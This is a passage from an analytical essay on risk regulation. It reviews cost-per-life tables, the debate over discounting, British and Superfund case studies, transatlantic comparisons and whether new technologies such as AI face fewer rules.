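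Heinzerling's other objections are to the cost per life-year itself, and they apply to Morrall's and OMB's tables as well. Most toxin controls prevent cancer, which often appears decades after exposure. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, a life-year saved 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter of one saved today. At Morrall's rate of 10 per cent, it counts for about a seventeenth. She argues that lives, unlike money, don't earn interest, and that people who die of cancer in 30 years still lose whole lives.

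Economists reply that if a government discounted money but counted future lives in full, it would never act, because each year it could save more lives by investing its budget for another year. Heinzerling answers that a government cannot postpone pollution control this way, because today's emissions cause the later deaths and only action today can prevent them. John Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, a response to an earlier article of hers, took the economists' side and stressed that tens of thousands of lives depend on allocating the money wisely.

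To test how much the dispute matters, suppose that every toxin control in the 1995 study prevented deaths 30 years later. Counting those deaths as if they happened today would cut the median cost from $2.8 million to about $650,000 per life-year, which is still more than 13 times the median for injury reduction. The same correction to Morrall's figures would cut the median cost for cancer rules from $37.6 million to about $2.2 million per life, only about four times the median for safety rules. A gap that small could easily come from errors in the estimates, so his comparison of cancer and safety rules depends heavily on a 10 per cent discount rate.

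The tables also leave out much of what environmental rules are for. Tengs and colleagues counted only years of life, so they left out benefits such as preventing asthma or saving a river. Deaths that analysts could not quantify counted as zero, and often cancer was the only cause of death they could quantify. Morrall and OMB subtracted some other benefits from costs, but only where they had figures. OMB acknowledges that a rule may look substantially worse than it is when an agency has not estimated its main benefits.

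Other errors make cancer rules look better than they are. Morrall thought that agencies routinely exaggerated cancer risks and that he had corrected only the most obvious cases. Cancer also tends to kill people later in life than accidents do, so counting life-years instead of lives would make cancer rules look even worse. Heinzerling objects to that method too, because it makes saving an old person worth less than saving a young one.

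### How much of the inconsistency is real

Two studies suggest that agencies favored rules that saved lives at lower cost. In Morrall's sample, the median cost per life saved was $2 million for final rules and $289 million for rejected ones. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), by ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, describes a study of cancer-causing chemicals at four agencies. The agencies tended to regulate vigorously when saving a life cost less than $2 million and not when it cost much more. Tengs, however, found no relationship between a regulation's cost-effectiveness and whether it was in force. If that were true, agencies would have done no better than choosing rules at random, but treating expensive rejected rules as implemented could produce the same result.

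Agencies therefore do filter out many of the worst proposals, but they still adopt some very expensive rules while leaving out much cheaper ones. The EPA put into force a rule on benzene in waste that cost $19 million per life-year saved. At the time of Tengs's data, OSHA had not adopted work practices for electricity generation that would cost $59,000 per life-year, though it did adopt a rule on the subject in 1994. This comparison holds up against Heinzerling's main objection, because only the EPA rule was in force at the time and the gap of more than 300 times is too wide for discounting alone to explain. Viscusi lists 12 final rules that cost more than $5 million per life saved. By his account, OIRA's parent office had never blocked a rule that cost less than $142 million per life.

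In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) extended his table to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. He still found wide differences, with rules against accidents and heart disease more cost-effective than rules against cancer. He also answered his critics, including those in law journals, and blamed most of their specific objections on mistakes and misrepresentations.

More recent comparisons are scarce and less dramatic. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates the cost per life saved above which a rule causes more deaths than it prevents. Rules can cause deaths because their costs make people poorer, and poorer people spend less on their health. If people cut health spending by 10 cents for each dollar they lose, and each $10 million cut leads to one death, a rule that costs $100 million would cause one death. It would have to save more than one life to reduce deaths overall.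 The paper's own estimate of the break-even point is between $75 million and $123 million per life saved.

On average estimates, all nine of the recent EPA air pollution rules they examined cost less than that and so reduced deaths overall. They doubt the EPA's benefit estimates, though, and think some of the rules might fail this test. A rule that cost $50 million per life saved would also pass, even though that is several times what governments say a life is worth. Still, three of the final rules in Viscusi's 1996 list would fail even before adjusting for inflation, unlike the newer rules.

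We cannot extend these results to regulation as a whole, because a cost-effectiveness table can include only rules with numerical estimates of their costs or benefits. McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020) argue in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* that most federal rules lack such estimates. Those rules could be better or worse than the ones in the table, and there is no reason to expect them to be average.

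### Hazards that the tables leave out

A hazard appears in these tables only if somebody has proposed a way to reduce it and estimated how many lives that would save. Tengs's list could include strengthening buildings against hurricanes, at $1.3 million per life-year, because there are records of how often hurricanes strike and how many people they kill. None of the tables covers a catastrophe that has never happened, so they omit advanced AI and hazard B from the first section, even though the measure against hazard B, at $1 million per expected life, would be cheap by the standards of Morrall's list.

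Livermore noted that agencies don't have to analyse a decision not to act, so researchers have no estimates to collect for the hazards that agencies have ignored most completely. The evidence in this literature is about inconsistent treatment of familiar hazards, such as spending too much on benzene and too little on electrical safety. It doesn't show whether governments neglect new dangers.

Even if someone added a distant catastrophe to the ranking, discounting would make it look trivial. Heinzerling points out that at 5 per cent a year, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. This problem does not arise for a catastrophe that might happen within the next few years, but its probability is hard to estimate. Until someone estimates that probability, a government that moved all its safety money to the top of such a ranking would save many more people from known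 hazards and spend nothing on hazard B.

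## Which explanation fits the evidence

Cost tables can show that governments treat hazards inconsistently, but not why. The psychological view, the political view and the view that uneven oversight is reasonable can each explain almost any single case after the fact. For example, a strict rule can be explained by saying that people dread the hazard, that a lobby wanted the rule, or that the rule prevents a lot of harm for its cost. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a set of hazards for which the explanations predict different levels of oversight.

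Few studies meet that standard, and no explanation is clearly best in the ones that come closest. Regulators weigh costs where the law lets them, but public opinion, organised interests and the wording of statutes explain much of the rest.

### Nine British regimes

*The Government of Risk*, by Hood and colleagues, compared nine British regulatory regimes. Three covered dangerous dogs outside the home, convicted paedophiles, and motor vehicles on local roads. The other six covered three hazards in two settings each: radon at home and at work, benzene in the open air and at work, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water.

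The pairs are useful because each compares the same substance in different settings. British employers have legal duties to control radon, while householders get little more than advice, even though people breathe in most of their radon at home. The toxicity of the gas can't explain that difference, because radon harms the lungs in the same way in both places.

Hood and colleagues considered three forces that might explain how strictly a risk is regulated. The first is market failure. On this account, the state steps in where people can't easily learn about a risk or avoid it, and where suing afterwards would not help. This would explain the radon rules, since an office worker can't easily test the building or move out of it. The second is public opinion, which would make regimes strictest where voters and newspapers demand action. The third is organised interests, which would make rules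 follow the wishes of the groups that lobby best, such as pesticide makers or farmers.

Their 1999 paper on four of these hazards tested the market failure explanation most directly, using the "minimal feasible response" baseline from the first section. The baseline gives a separate prediction for each of a regime's jobs. For example, a shopper can't see pesticide on an apple, so the state should test fruit. Once she knows the results, she can buy a different apple, so there is less need for a legal limit. The case for a limit is stronger for tap water, which a household can't easily change.

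Hood and colleagues found that only one of the four regimes, the one for dangerous dogs, fitted the baseline, though not completely. The regimes for domestic radon, benzene and pesticides had more regulation than expected in some respects and less in others. Public opinion and well-organised interests both seemed to have shaped the regimes, sometimes in opposite directions.

Dogs fitted best, which is odd because Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991, within months of widely reported attacks, and critics still cite it as a law made in panic. But passers-by can't avoid other people's dogs, and suing an owner who has no money achieves little, so state action is also warranted under the market-failure baseline. Since two of the explanations predict strict rules on dogs, we can't use this case to decide which is right.

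The other three regimes are more informative because some exceeded the baseline and others fell short of it. That counts against any theory in which governments err in only one direction, whether because panic alone drives them to overregulate or because industry always gets its way.

The comparison doesn't refute the broader view that uneven oversight is reasonable, because its baseline leaves out how much a remedy costs and how well it works. For example, a government could sensibly do more than the minimum about pesticides if testing fruit were cheap. Nine regimes are also too few to separate three overlapping influences statistically, and the results depend on how strong the researchers judged each influence to be.

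The differences rule out some very general explanations. Regulatory Frontlines notes that Hood and colleagues found no uniform approach to regulating risk even within one country. They concluded that the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", one preoccupied with the hazards that modern life creates, could not fully explain how states regulate risk. A preoccupation shared by a whole country can't explain why it regulates some hazards more strictly than others.

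### One agency and many waste dumps

Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, offers far more cases. Congress created it in 1980, after Love Canal. The EPA applies one law to one kind of hazard at hundreds of sites, so researchers can ask why the agency is stricter at some than at others.

A cleanup programme this expensive fits the view that governments respond to public fear. *Paying for Permanence* (Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) notes that experts ranked toxic waste sites sixteenth among 31 environmental problems, while the public ranked them first. The average cleanup cost $27 million.

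The EPA scores each site from 0 to 100 for its potential to do damage through groundwater, surface water and air, and a site that scores above 28.5 joins a national priority list. The agency then sets a target risk, meaning the lifetime chance of cancer that will remain after the cleanup, usually between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. By law, it must ignore cost at this stage. It may consider cost when it then chooses a remedy, such as covering the soil, moving it to a landfill or burning it.

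Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, used data on 130 sites to test whether efficiency, errors in judging risk or political factors explained these decisions. They found that political factors and errors of judgement largely determined the target risk.

One of the errors was anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. For example, an official who has just read that a site poses a 1-in-10 risk might feel that 1 in 10,000 is safe enough, while one who started from 1 in 1,000 might insist on 1 in a million. The decisions also fitted the availability heuristic, in which people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Most experiments on these habits used students or other volunteers, so it matters that the same patterns appear in an agency's decisions about real sites. Still, something other than anchoring might have produced the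 pattern attributed to it, since the pattern doesn't show what officials were thinking.

Regulators also failed to distinguish between risks to people already living near a site and risks to people who might live there one day. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) add in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* that the agency did not explicitly consider how many people were at risk.

The economist Price Fishback, reviewing the pair's book *Calculating Risks* for the Independent Institute, lists the local political factors as voter turnout, the strength of environmental groups and the voting records of an area's representatives and senators. Residents have good reason to lobby for an expensive cleanup because other people pay most of the bill, which resembles Wilson's client politics. People were more careful with their own money. House prices near polluted sites in Grand Rapids,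 Michigan, implied that buyers valued a statistical life at about $5 million. At many sites, the EPA was spending far more than that to prevent a single case of cancer.

Viscusi and Hamilton also looked at the cost per cancer case averted. They used quantile regression, which estimates how a factor affects the expensive or cheap end of a range instead of only the average. Politics had the greatest influence on the least efficient cleanups. One plausible reason is that cleanups that prevent almost no cancers need political help, unlike those that prevent many cheaply.

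### The cost of preventing a cancer

Many cleanups were inefficient. A companion study, Hamilton and Viscusi's *How costly is “clean”?* (1999), estimated the benefits and costs at 150 sites. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, the cleanups would cost $2.2 billion and prevent 731 cancers, an average of $3 million per case. That is less than the usual value of a statistical life, so the programme as a whole appears to be worth its cost.

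The average is misleading because nearly all the benefit came from one site. Michael Gough, a critic of the programme who reviewed the book in *Superfund: The High Cost of Environmental Alarmism* (2000), reports that a single Californian site accounted for 652 of the 731 cases. The other 149 sites had 79 cases between them. If the Californian cleanup cost no more than the average one, the others cost about $28 million per case. At 101 of the 145 sites where cleanup would prevent any cancer, it cost more than $100 million per case.

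The Californian figure is itself doubtful. The site contained PCBs, industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment, but they lay under a paved car park, so people would be exposed only if someone removed the asphalt.

Hamilton and Viscusi calculated the effect of capping EPA cleanup spending at $5 million per case prevented. By Gough's account, spending would fall from about $2 billion to less than $100 million and would still prevent between 670 and 705 cases. The remaining $1.9 billion or so was therefore preventing only 26 to 61 cases, at roughly $31 million to $73 million each. Judged by this marginal cost, the spending was much more wasteful than the average of $3 million per case suggests.

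### An agency that did weigh cost

Gupta and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same agency. They studied 110 sites, 32 where companies had treated timber and 78 contaminated with PCBs. At a typical site, engineers had drawn up three to twelve possible remedies and priced each one. The researchers estimated how a remedy's cost and type changed the chance that the EPA would choose it.

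The agency was less likely to choose a more expensive remedy, other things being equal, but it also strongly preferred permanent solutions. It chose to dig up the soil and treat it on site in 73 per cent of decisions at timber sites and 62 per cent at PCB sites. At a PCB site with 10,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil, it was willing to spend about $12 million more to treat the waste than to contain it. At sites with more than 15,000 cubic yards, this rose to about $36 million. The estimate for timber sites was $11.4 million, but its standard error was slightly larger than the estimate, so it is much less reliable.

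The benefit of the extra spending is unclear. Suppose covering a site with a cap costs $400,000 and the cap needs replacing every 15 years forever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, all those caps together cost about $770,000 in today's money, compared with $5 million for burning the soil once. Gupta and colleagues calculated that burning would be cheaper in this example only at a discount rate below about 0.5 per cent. They didn't conclude that permanence is worthless, though. If a cap fails and chemicals reach the groundwater, a new cap may not undo the damage.

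*Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund*, an earlier Resources for the Future account by the same researchers, also reports that the EPA ignored cost when choosing the target risk, as the law required, and weighed it only when choosing a remedy, as the law allowed. In 1986 Congress told the agency to prefer permanent remedies, but Gupta and colleagues found no sign that it chose on-site treatment more often afterward.

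This is good evidence for what the political view says about mandates. Officials weighed cost carefully in one decision and ignored it in the other. A difference in psychology can't explain that, since the same agency made both decisions about the same sites.

The two teams measured politics differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about it. Gupta and colleagues used the race and income of people living nearby and found little sign that either affected the choice of remedy. Viscusi and Hamilton used measures of political activity, and a poor neighbourhood can still organise well. The teams conflict more directly over fairness, because Gough reports that in Hamilton and Viscusi's sample the wealthier, better-educated and more influential communities got more extensive cleanups. It therefore remains unsettled whether the programme favoured richer areas.

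More importantly for matching oversight to harm, they agree that the number of people exposed had little of the effect it should have had. The expected number of cancers at a site depends on how many people the chemicals can reach. But Resources for the Future reports that the EPA set laxer target risks for urban sites than for suburban and rural ones, and that location had little effect on the choice of remedy. The researchers suggest that the agency may have wanted to avoid digging near large numbers of people, since excavation can spread contaminated soil.

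### What a count of cancers misses

Katherine Probst, a specialist in the programme, objects in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* (2000) that Hamilton and Viscusi compared the whole cost of a cleanup with only the cancers it would prevent, because they had little data on other harms. Old mines are among the most expensive sites to clean up, and the main danger at many of them is lead, which damages the nervous system. By that comparison, a cleanup that protected hundreds of children from lead but prevented no cancers would look like a complete waste of money.

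Her objection weakens the estimates of cost per case at such sites more than the findings about politics. It could explain the political findings too only if lead and other hazards were worse in places with high turnout or active environmental groups. That is possible, but nothing in these studies suggests it.

Probst also thinks the choice of risk measure is a question of values. Fishback gives an example in which 1,000 people at site A each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of cancer, while 40,000 people at site B each face a 1-in-10,000 chance. Cleaning up either site costs $200 million. Cleaning up site B would prevent four cancers instead of one, but the EPA's rules put site A first because each person there faces ten times the risk. Probst replies that counting only total cases would leave pollution in place unless its victims were "lucky enough to be many in number".

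The argument from fairness applies here too, so some of what looks like bias could be a deliberate choice to protect the people most at risk. Spending to protect hypothetical future residents is harder to defend. Only 14 of the 150 sites had anyone living on them, and the EPA often assumed that somebody would build houses there later. Probst points out that this happened at Love Canal, where a neighbourhood grew up on an old industrial site.

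The EPA moved towards its critics' position in 1995, when it began to base remedies on the likely future use of the land. Cleanups became cheaper and left more waste in the ground. They also came to depend on legal controls to stop people from building in the wrong place, and Probst says nobody had settled who would enforce those controls. The change shows that at least part of the earlier strictness came from a policy officials could revise, not from a fixed habit of mind.

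### A hundred risks drawn at random

The British and Superfund studies compare hazards or sites within one country. Comparing countries can test another version of the perception view, in which a whole society is cautious or bold. Many commentators describe Europeans as nervous about technology and Americans as optimistic. If national attitudes determined how strict rules were, either Europe or the United States would be stricter about most hazards.

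In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this on 100 risks drawn at random rather than hazards they picked themselves. They searched for every English-language study since 1970 that listed or ranked risks, and collected nearly 12,000 entries. Merging duplicates, such as "policework" and "being a policeman", left 2,878 risks, from which they drew the sample.

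Two researchers then looked up the laws on each risk and independently scored every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave a year +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or, as often happened, they couldn't tell. For ozone, for example, the European Union set a lower limit than the United States but allowed pollution to exceed it 26 times a year, while the United States allowed this only once. The researchers also recorded how confident they were, so that doubtful scores would count for less, and settled their differences by discussion.

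The average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. A large overall difference would probably have shown up, because the margin of error on the weighted average was only about 0.07 either way on a scale from −1 to +1.

The average conceals a good deal of variety among individual risks.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
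|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards stricter rules in Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards stricter rules in the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

After about 1990, European rules became slightly stricter overall relative to American ones. The shift was no bigger than if three to six of the 100 risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

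David Vogel, an American political scientist, sees a much larger change, with the United States generally stricter until about 1990 and Europe stricter since. He attributes this to changes in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria for judging policies. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), written by most of the team behind the 100-risk study, replies that only 5 per cent of their sample reversed in the way he describes. It also disputes the timing of one of his causes, because American presidents had required cost-benefit analysis at least a decade before 1990 and the European Union adopted a similar requirement from 2001. The team attributes strictness to the particular crises, people and institutions involved in each risk.

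That conclusion allows both fear and lobbying as explanations, but their roles differ by hazard. This fits the British evidence, where public opinion and interest groups mattered in different ways for different regulatory regimes.

### Why hand-picked comparisons mislead

The elephant in the 2013 title comes from the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and decide that it is a snake, a tree trunk or a wall. A writer who looks only at genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change will conclude that Europe became more cautious than the United States. One who looks only at mad cow disease, smoking and fine particles in the air will conclude the opposite. Wiener and colleagues found that all six examples were accurate.

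With 21 risks moving one way and 14 the other, an author could pick plenty of examples of either trend. Random selection prevents this because every risk on the list has the same chance of inclusion, whichever trend it supports. Tegmark's comparison of AI with sandwiches has the same weakness as a hand-picked list. He chose the two products because the contrast was striking, so the comparison doesn't show how often a dangerous product gets less oversight than a safe one.

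Random selection gives every risk equal weight, so it could understate a real change in how governments treat major hazards. Vogel's cases include some of the most important disputes in the field. Hammitt and colleagues also drew their list mostly from academic studies of the risks that people worry about, so the sample could not include a danger that no one had yet noticed.

The scores also don't show whether either side's rules match the harm, because they record only which side was stricter, not by how much. If Europe were stricter on a hazard that kills ten people a year and America were stricter on one that kills 10,000, the two scores would cancel out, although the American rules could be preventing far more deaths. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also compared laws as written, without checking whether anyone enforced them.

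A tie can mean that neither side regulates the hazard. For 12 of the 100 risks, the researchers found no rules in either Europe or the United States, possibly because none existed, and scored both as equally cautious for all 35 years.

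## Whether new technologies face fewer rules or more

None of those comparisons covered whether a hazard's age affects how strictly governments regulate it. A popular explanation for AI's lack of binding rules is that the technology is too new. One reader of Katja Grace's blog argued that many industries that are heavily regulated today faced much less regulation in the eighteenth century, and that social media is only now getting real laws after about 20 years. If that explanation is right, AI will eventually get binding rules too.

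Some legal scholars have long argued that American law regulates new technologies more strictly than old ones. If they are right, the light regulation of AI is harder to explain, because AI is new.

### Standards for old hazards, permission for new ones

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that Congress wants to reduce familiar dangers and keep out unfamiliar ones. It handles old hazards through standard setting, which lets a company continue an activity until the regulator shows that a limit is needed. New hazards go through screening, which forbids an activity until the company shows that it is acceptably safe.

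In 1983, the government set standards for burning coal but screened new nuclear plants. The EPA screened new pesticides and mostly left old ones alone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve new food additives, but not ingredients that scientists generally recognised as safe when the agency polled them in the late 1950s.

| | Standard setting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case | The agency | The company |
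| Who pays for the evidence | The agency | The company |
| Who loses from delay | People exposed to the hazard | The company and its would-be customers |
| Whether the cost of compliance counts | Usually, in some form | Rarely |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose that, based on the available studies, an old chemical and a new one each have a 20 per cent chance of being seriously harmful. An agency that must show that harm is more likely than not can't restrict the old chemical, while a maker that must show that its product is safe can't sell the new one.

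The cost of the evidence can also keep safe products off the market. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests but would earn its maker only $19 million, so the company never applies. Screening also favours large projects, because one licence for a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant costs less than two licences for 500-megawatt plants.

### Benzene and cotton dust

Huber's best evidence that procedure changes outcomes comes from two Supreme Court cases about OSHA, which regulates workplaces by standard setting.

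In 1978 OSHA cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had strong evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at high concentrations, but little evidence about 10 parts per million. OSHA was trying to become what Huber calls a screening agency: its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and then to require the lowest level that industry could achieve. When it proposed the new limit, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was achievable, but not on whether 10 was dangerous.

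The Court struck down the limit in 1980. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote that the agency had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. He noted that Congress had put the burden of proof on industry in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. Only two other justices joined his passage on the burden of proof. Still, five in all voted against the limit, and later courts have treated the "significant risk" test as binding.

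The risk may well have been significant. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years, which is up to 1 death for every 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might call a risk of death twice as high, 1 in 1,000, significant. He objected that OSHA itself had never found the benzene risk significant. The agency then prepared a risk assessment and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, nine years after its first attempt. In the meantime, employers saved the cost of compliance, and some workers breathed more benzene than they would have under the limit.

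The second case was about cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. OSHA limited the dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre. It expected 13 per cent of yarn workers to get at least the mildest form of the disease even at that level, compared with 25 per cent under the industry's preferred limit of 500. The agency rejected the union's proposed limit of 100 because the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

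Manufacturers argued that OSHA should have shown that the benefits were worth the cost. Brennan (1981) replied for the majority in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* that the law required protection "to the extent feasible", and that feasible meant capable of being done. Huber still sees the law as sensitive to cost, because a limit that threatened the whole industry would not be feasible. The FDA faced no such restriction when it refused a food additive.

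But a feasibility test can still produce very expensive rules. OSHA's 1978 limit on arsenic, an old hazard, was one of the most expensive per life saved on Morrall's list. Huber's evidence therefore supports the claim that standards for old hazards come late and are hard to justify in court, but not the claim that they are lenient once issued.

### Why legislators prefer to exclude the new

Huber doubts two possible explanations for the split. The first is that regulators know enough about old hazards to write standards for them, but good information was still scarce about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. The second is that people fear rare catastrophes more than common killers, but old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. A dam failure can flood a town, for example. If this fear determined the procedure, Congress would screen old sources of catastrophe as well as new ones.

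This reply deals with only half of the psychological view. Slovic and his colleagues found that unfamiliarity, as well as dread, makes a hazard feel risky, and people who fear the unfamiliar would want exactly the split that Huber describes. Huber also gives public feeling a role elsewhere in his argument, where he says that Americans have lost their taste for technological adventure and that strict rules lead people to infer that a product is dangerous and to demand even stricter rules.

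Huber gives more credence to the economist Robert Crandall's suggestion that older industrial states used the rules against newer rivals in the South and West. But he thinks the main reason is that the costs of regulating old hazards are easier to see. A factory owner who has to install filters knows the price, and customers notice when a product they like disappears. Keeping a new product off the market seems to cost nothing, because the people who would have benefited don't know what they have missed. Vogel (2003), in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, also says approvals for new products tend to be more cautious than restrictions on existing ones, partly because the costs of restricting existing products are more politically visible.

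On this reasoning, a technology stops counting as new once enough people would notice losing it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, before most legislatures had begun to debate rules for such models. Its developers also had the money to lobby. Huber's explanation therefore predicts that legislators would hesitate to restrict AI, even though his general rule that new hazards face screening predicts the opposite.

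### When screening protects the older danger

Huber says it is "plainly wrong" to believe that excluding a new risk costs less, partly because many new products replace something more dangerous. The FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leaked into the drink. The law did not let it compare that risk with the risk from glass bottles, which Huber says had exploded and injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. The United States also banned one artificial sweetener, cyclamate, and allowed another, saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one of the two countries had banned the safer product.

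Power stations are a better test because economists can measure what their owners did. Since the 1970s, American law has required stricter pollution controls on new plants than on existing ones, under a programme called New Source Review. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Lence, 2006) reports suggestive evidence that the programme kept coal plants running longer in areas with the strictest rules. Because an upgrade could make an old plant count legally as new, the risk of enforcement led owners to invest less. But the study found no discernible effect on fuel efficiency, so it doesn't show that the old plants became dirtier.

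The usual defence of this approach was that sudden changes would upset owners' expectations and that fitting pollution controls during construction is much cheaper than adding them later (Hsu 2006, *What's Old Is New*). If a filter costs $50 million on a new plant and $100 million on an old one, the same money cuts twice as much pollution at new plants. Legislators can therefore be right that reducing new risks costs less, but they go wrong when they ignore the old plants that keep running because new ones have become more expensive.

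### Technologies "born free"

Huber's examples all come from areas that Congress had already decided to regulate, so they can't show what happens to a technology that no statute covers.

Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation discussed earlier, separates technologies that are "born free" from those born into "regulatory captivity". He said on the podcast *When Innovation Breaks Rules* (Burrus and Powell, 2020) that drones were born captive because the Federal Aviation Administration tried to fit them into its old categories of aeroplanes and hobby models. He thinks driverless cars are essentially "rolling computers" and would face few rules if regulators didn't see them as cars. Smartphones and social media were born free because they had no obvious existing regulator.

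One of the hosts, Aaron Ross Powell, asked whether the old categories might be sensible. Aviation rules exist because flying objects can hit people and other aircraft, and a drone can do both. Thierer replied that this sounds good in theory, but that governments write rules for one technology and then expect the next to fit them. That is a fair objection to requiring mirrors on a driverless car, but it doesn't answer Powell's point about collisions.

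New rules can also loosen existing restrictions on a technology. A reader's comment under Princeton CITP's *Regulation and Anti-Regulation* points out that the 2016 drone rule expanded what people could legally do. Before then, a business generally needed an individual exemption to fly a drone commercially. Anyone counting rules would have recorded the 2016 rule as an increase in regulation.

A new technology can also start out with few rules because lawmakers decided it should. In testimony published by the R Street Institute, Thierer says American lawmakers rejected the regulatory models of the analogue era for digital technology. He also notes that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, though a large home market and plentiful venture capital must have helped. Consumer protection and other general laws still applied throughout.

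### Agencies that wait

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the Harvard legal scholar Wansley (2016) found the same gap and thought it was a failure. Wansley asked why American agencies had not regulated fracking (breaking rock underground to release oil and gas), e-cigarettes or driverless cars.

His answer begins with the same rulemaking demands that Livermore describes, from answering public comments to defending the rule in court. An agency can't meet them convincingly for a technology whose effects nobody has measured, so it waits. Meanwhile, the industry grows, gains customers and learns to lobby. By the time the agency has evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule.

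Huber and Wansley reach opposite conclusions partly because they studied different hazards. Huber looked at products for which Congress had already required permission, while Wansley chose technologies that agencies had left alone. Neither sampled at random, and Wansley accepts that he can't prove his claims in the abstract and has to rely on examples.

Both views can apply to the same technology. Thierer considers driverless cars captive, while Wansley thinks they lack regulation. American carmakers have to meet federal standards but certify their own vehicles, so the government does not approve each new model before sale. In 2016, old standards assumed that a car had a steering wheel and a human driver, so a company could face a pointless rule about a driverless car's dashboard. No federal standard covered how well the software drove, although that was the car's most important safety feature.

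### Whether computation feels beyond the law

Katja Grace suspects instead that AI has few rules because it runs on computers, and people feel that ideas and information should be free and can't do anything by themselves. She describes a friend's thought experiment in which companies breed living creatures that can already match people at many tasks. Governments would surely react differently to the creatures than to AI, even though both would have the same abilities. She expects the feeling about information to fade as software causes more events in the physical world.

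Banking happens largely online, as the reply points out, so this feeling doesn't protect every computation. Grace had already made an exception for money, but there are others. American law treats some medical software as a medical device, and for years the government restricted exports of encryption code, even though such code is close to pure mathematics.

A weaker version of her idea is still consistent with the banking example. Banks needed licences long before they had computers, so regulators only had to keep existing rules in force when customers moved online. Legislators might still be slow to create a new licence for something that has only existed as software, because computation feels harmless.

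That version is hard to distinguish from simple delay, because regulators were also slow to act on fracking and e-cigarettes, which are physical. A better test would be a physical technology that is new, frightening and not covered by any existing licence, and made-to-order DNA comes close.

### Testing a compromise on eight technologies

Huber and Thierer could both be right. A new product in a category that already needs a licence gets strict screening, while a new kind of technology isn't screened until a legislature passes a statute for it.

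Since 1938, American companies have had to submit evidence about each new drug before selling it, however little it resembles earlier ones. Vogel reports that nearly four times as many new medicines reached the market in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s, and that 13 of 14 important drugs in one government study were available in Europe years earlier. The delay was avoidable. Approvals became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, even though companies still bore the burden of proof.

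Nuclear reactors also fit this pattern. At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor, and it received certification in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application, which supports Huber's point that screening is hard on small plants. But regulators also have to decide what counts as a reactor. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which are less demanding than those for reactors. No one could have predicted that choice from the compromise.

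Huber's argument fits genetically modified crops less well, because the United States and Europe classified the same seeds differently. In 1986 the American government decided that existing laws were enough. The EPA therefore screens crops that produce their own insecticide as it would a pesticide, while the FDA has treated most food from modified crops much like other food and invited companies to consult it voluntarily. In 1990 the European Community made genetic modification a legal category of its own and required consent before anyone released a modified organism. Europe did this before an industry had grown up, four years before the first genetically modified food, a tomato, went on sale in America, and its screening was as strict as Huber would expect.

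Social media shows that an early law can free a technology instead of restricting it. In 1996, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. American law had required radio stations to hold licences since the 1920s, so legislators had a model for licensing mass communication and chose not to apply it. Facebook opened in 2004, and the European Union did not pass its main law on large platforms until 2022.

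DNA synthesis supports the compromise most clearly. An American laboratory needs federal registration to keep Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria, because they are on a list of dangerous organisms. Companies that make DNA to order are a newer kind of business. In 2010 the government published guidance asking them to check whether customers were ordering parts of dangerous organisms, but no federal statute required them to follow it. A 2024 framework covered only purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it. DNA is physical and engineered disease is easy to dread, so neither Grace's hypothesis nor public fear predicts such light rules.

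Fracking is the case that fits the compromise worst. American law already required permits for injecting fluids underground, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that this requirement covered fracking. The compromise predicts strict screening from then on, but in 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from the federal programme, as we might expect from Wilson's account of what organised industries can win.

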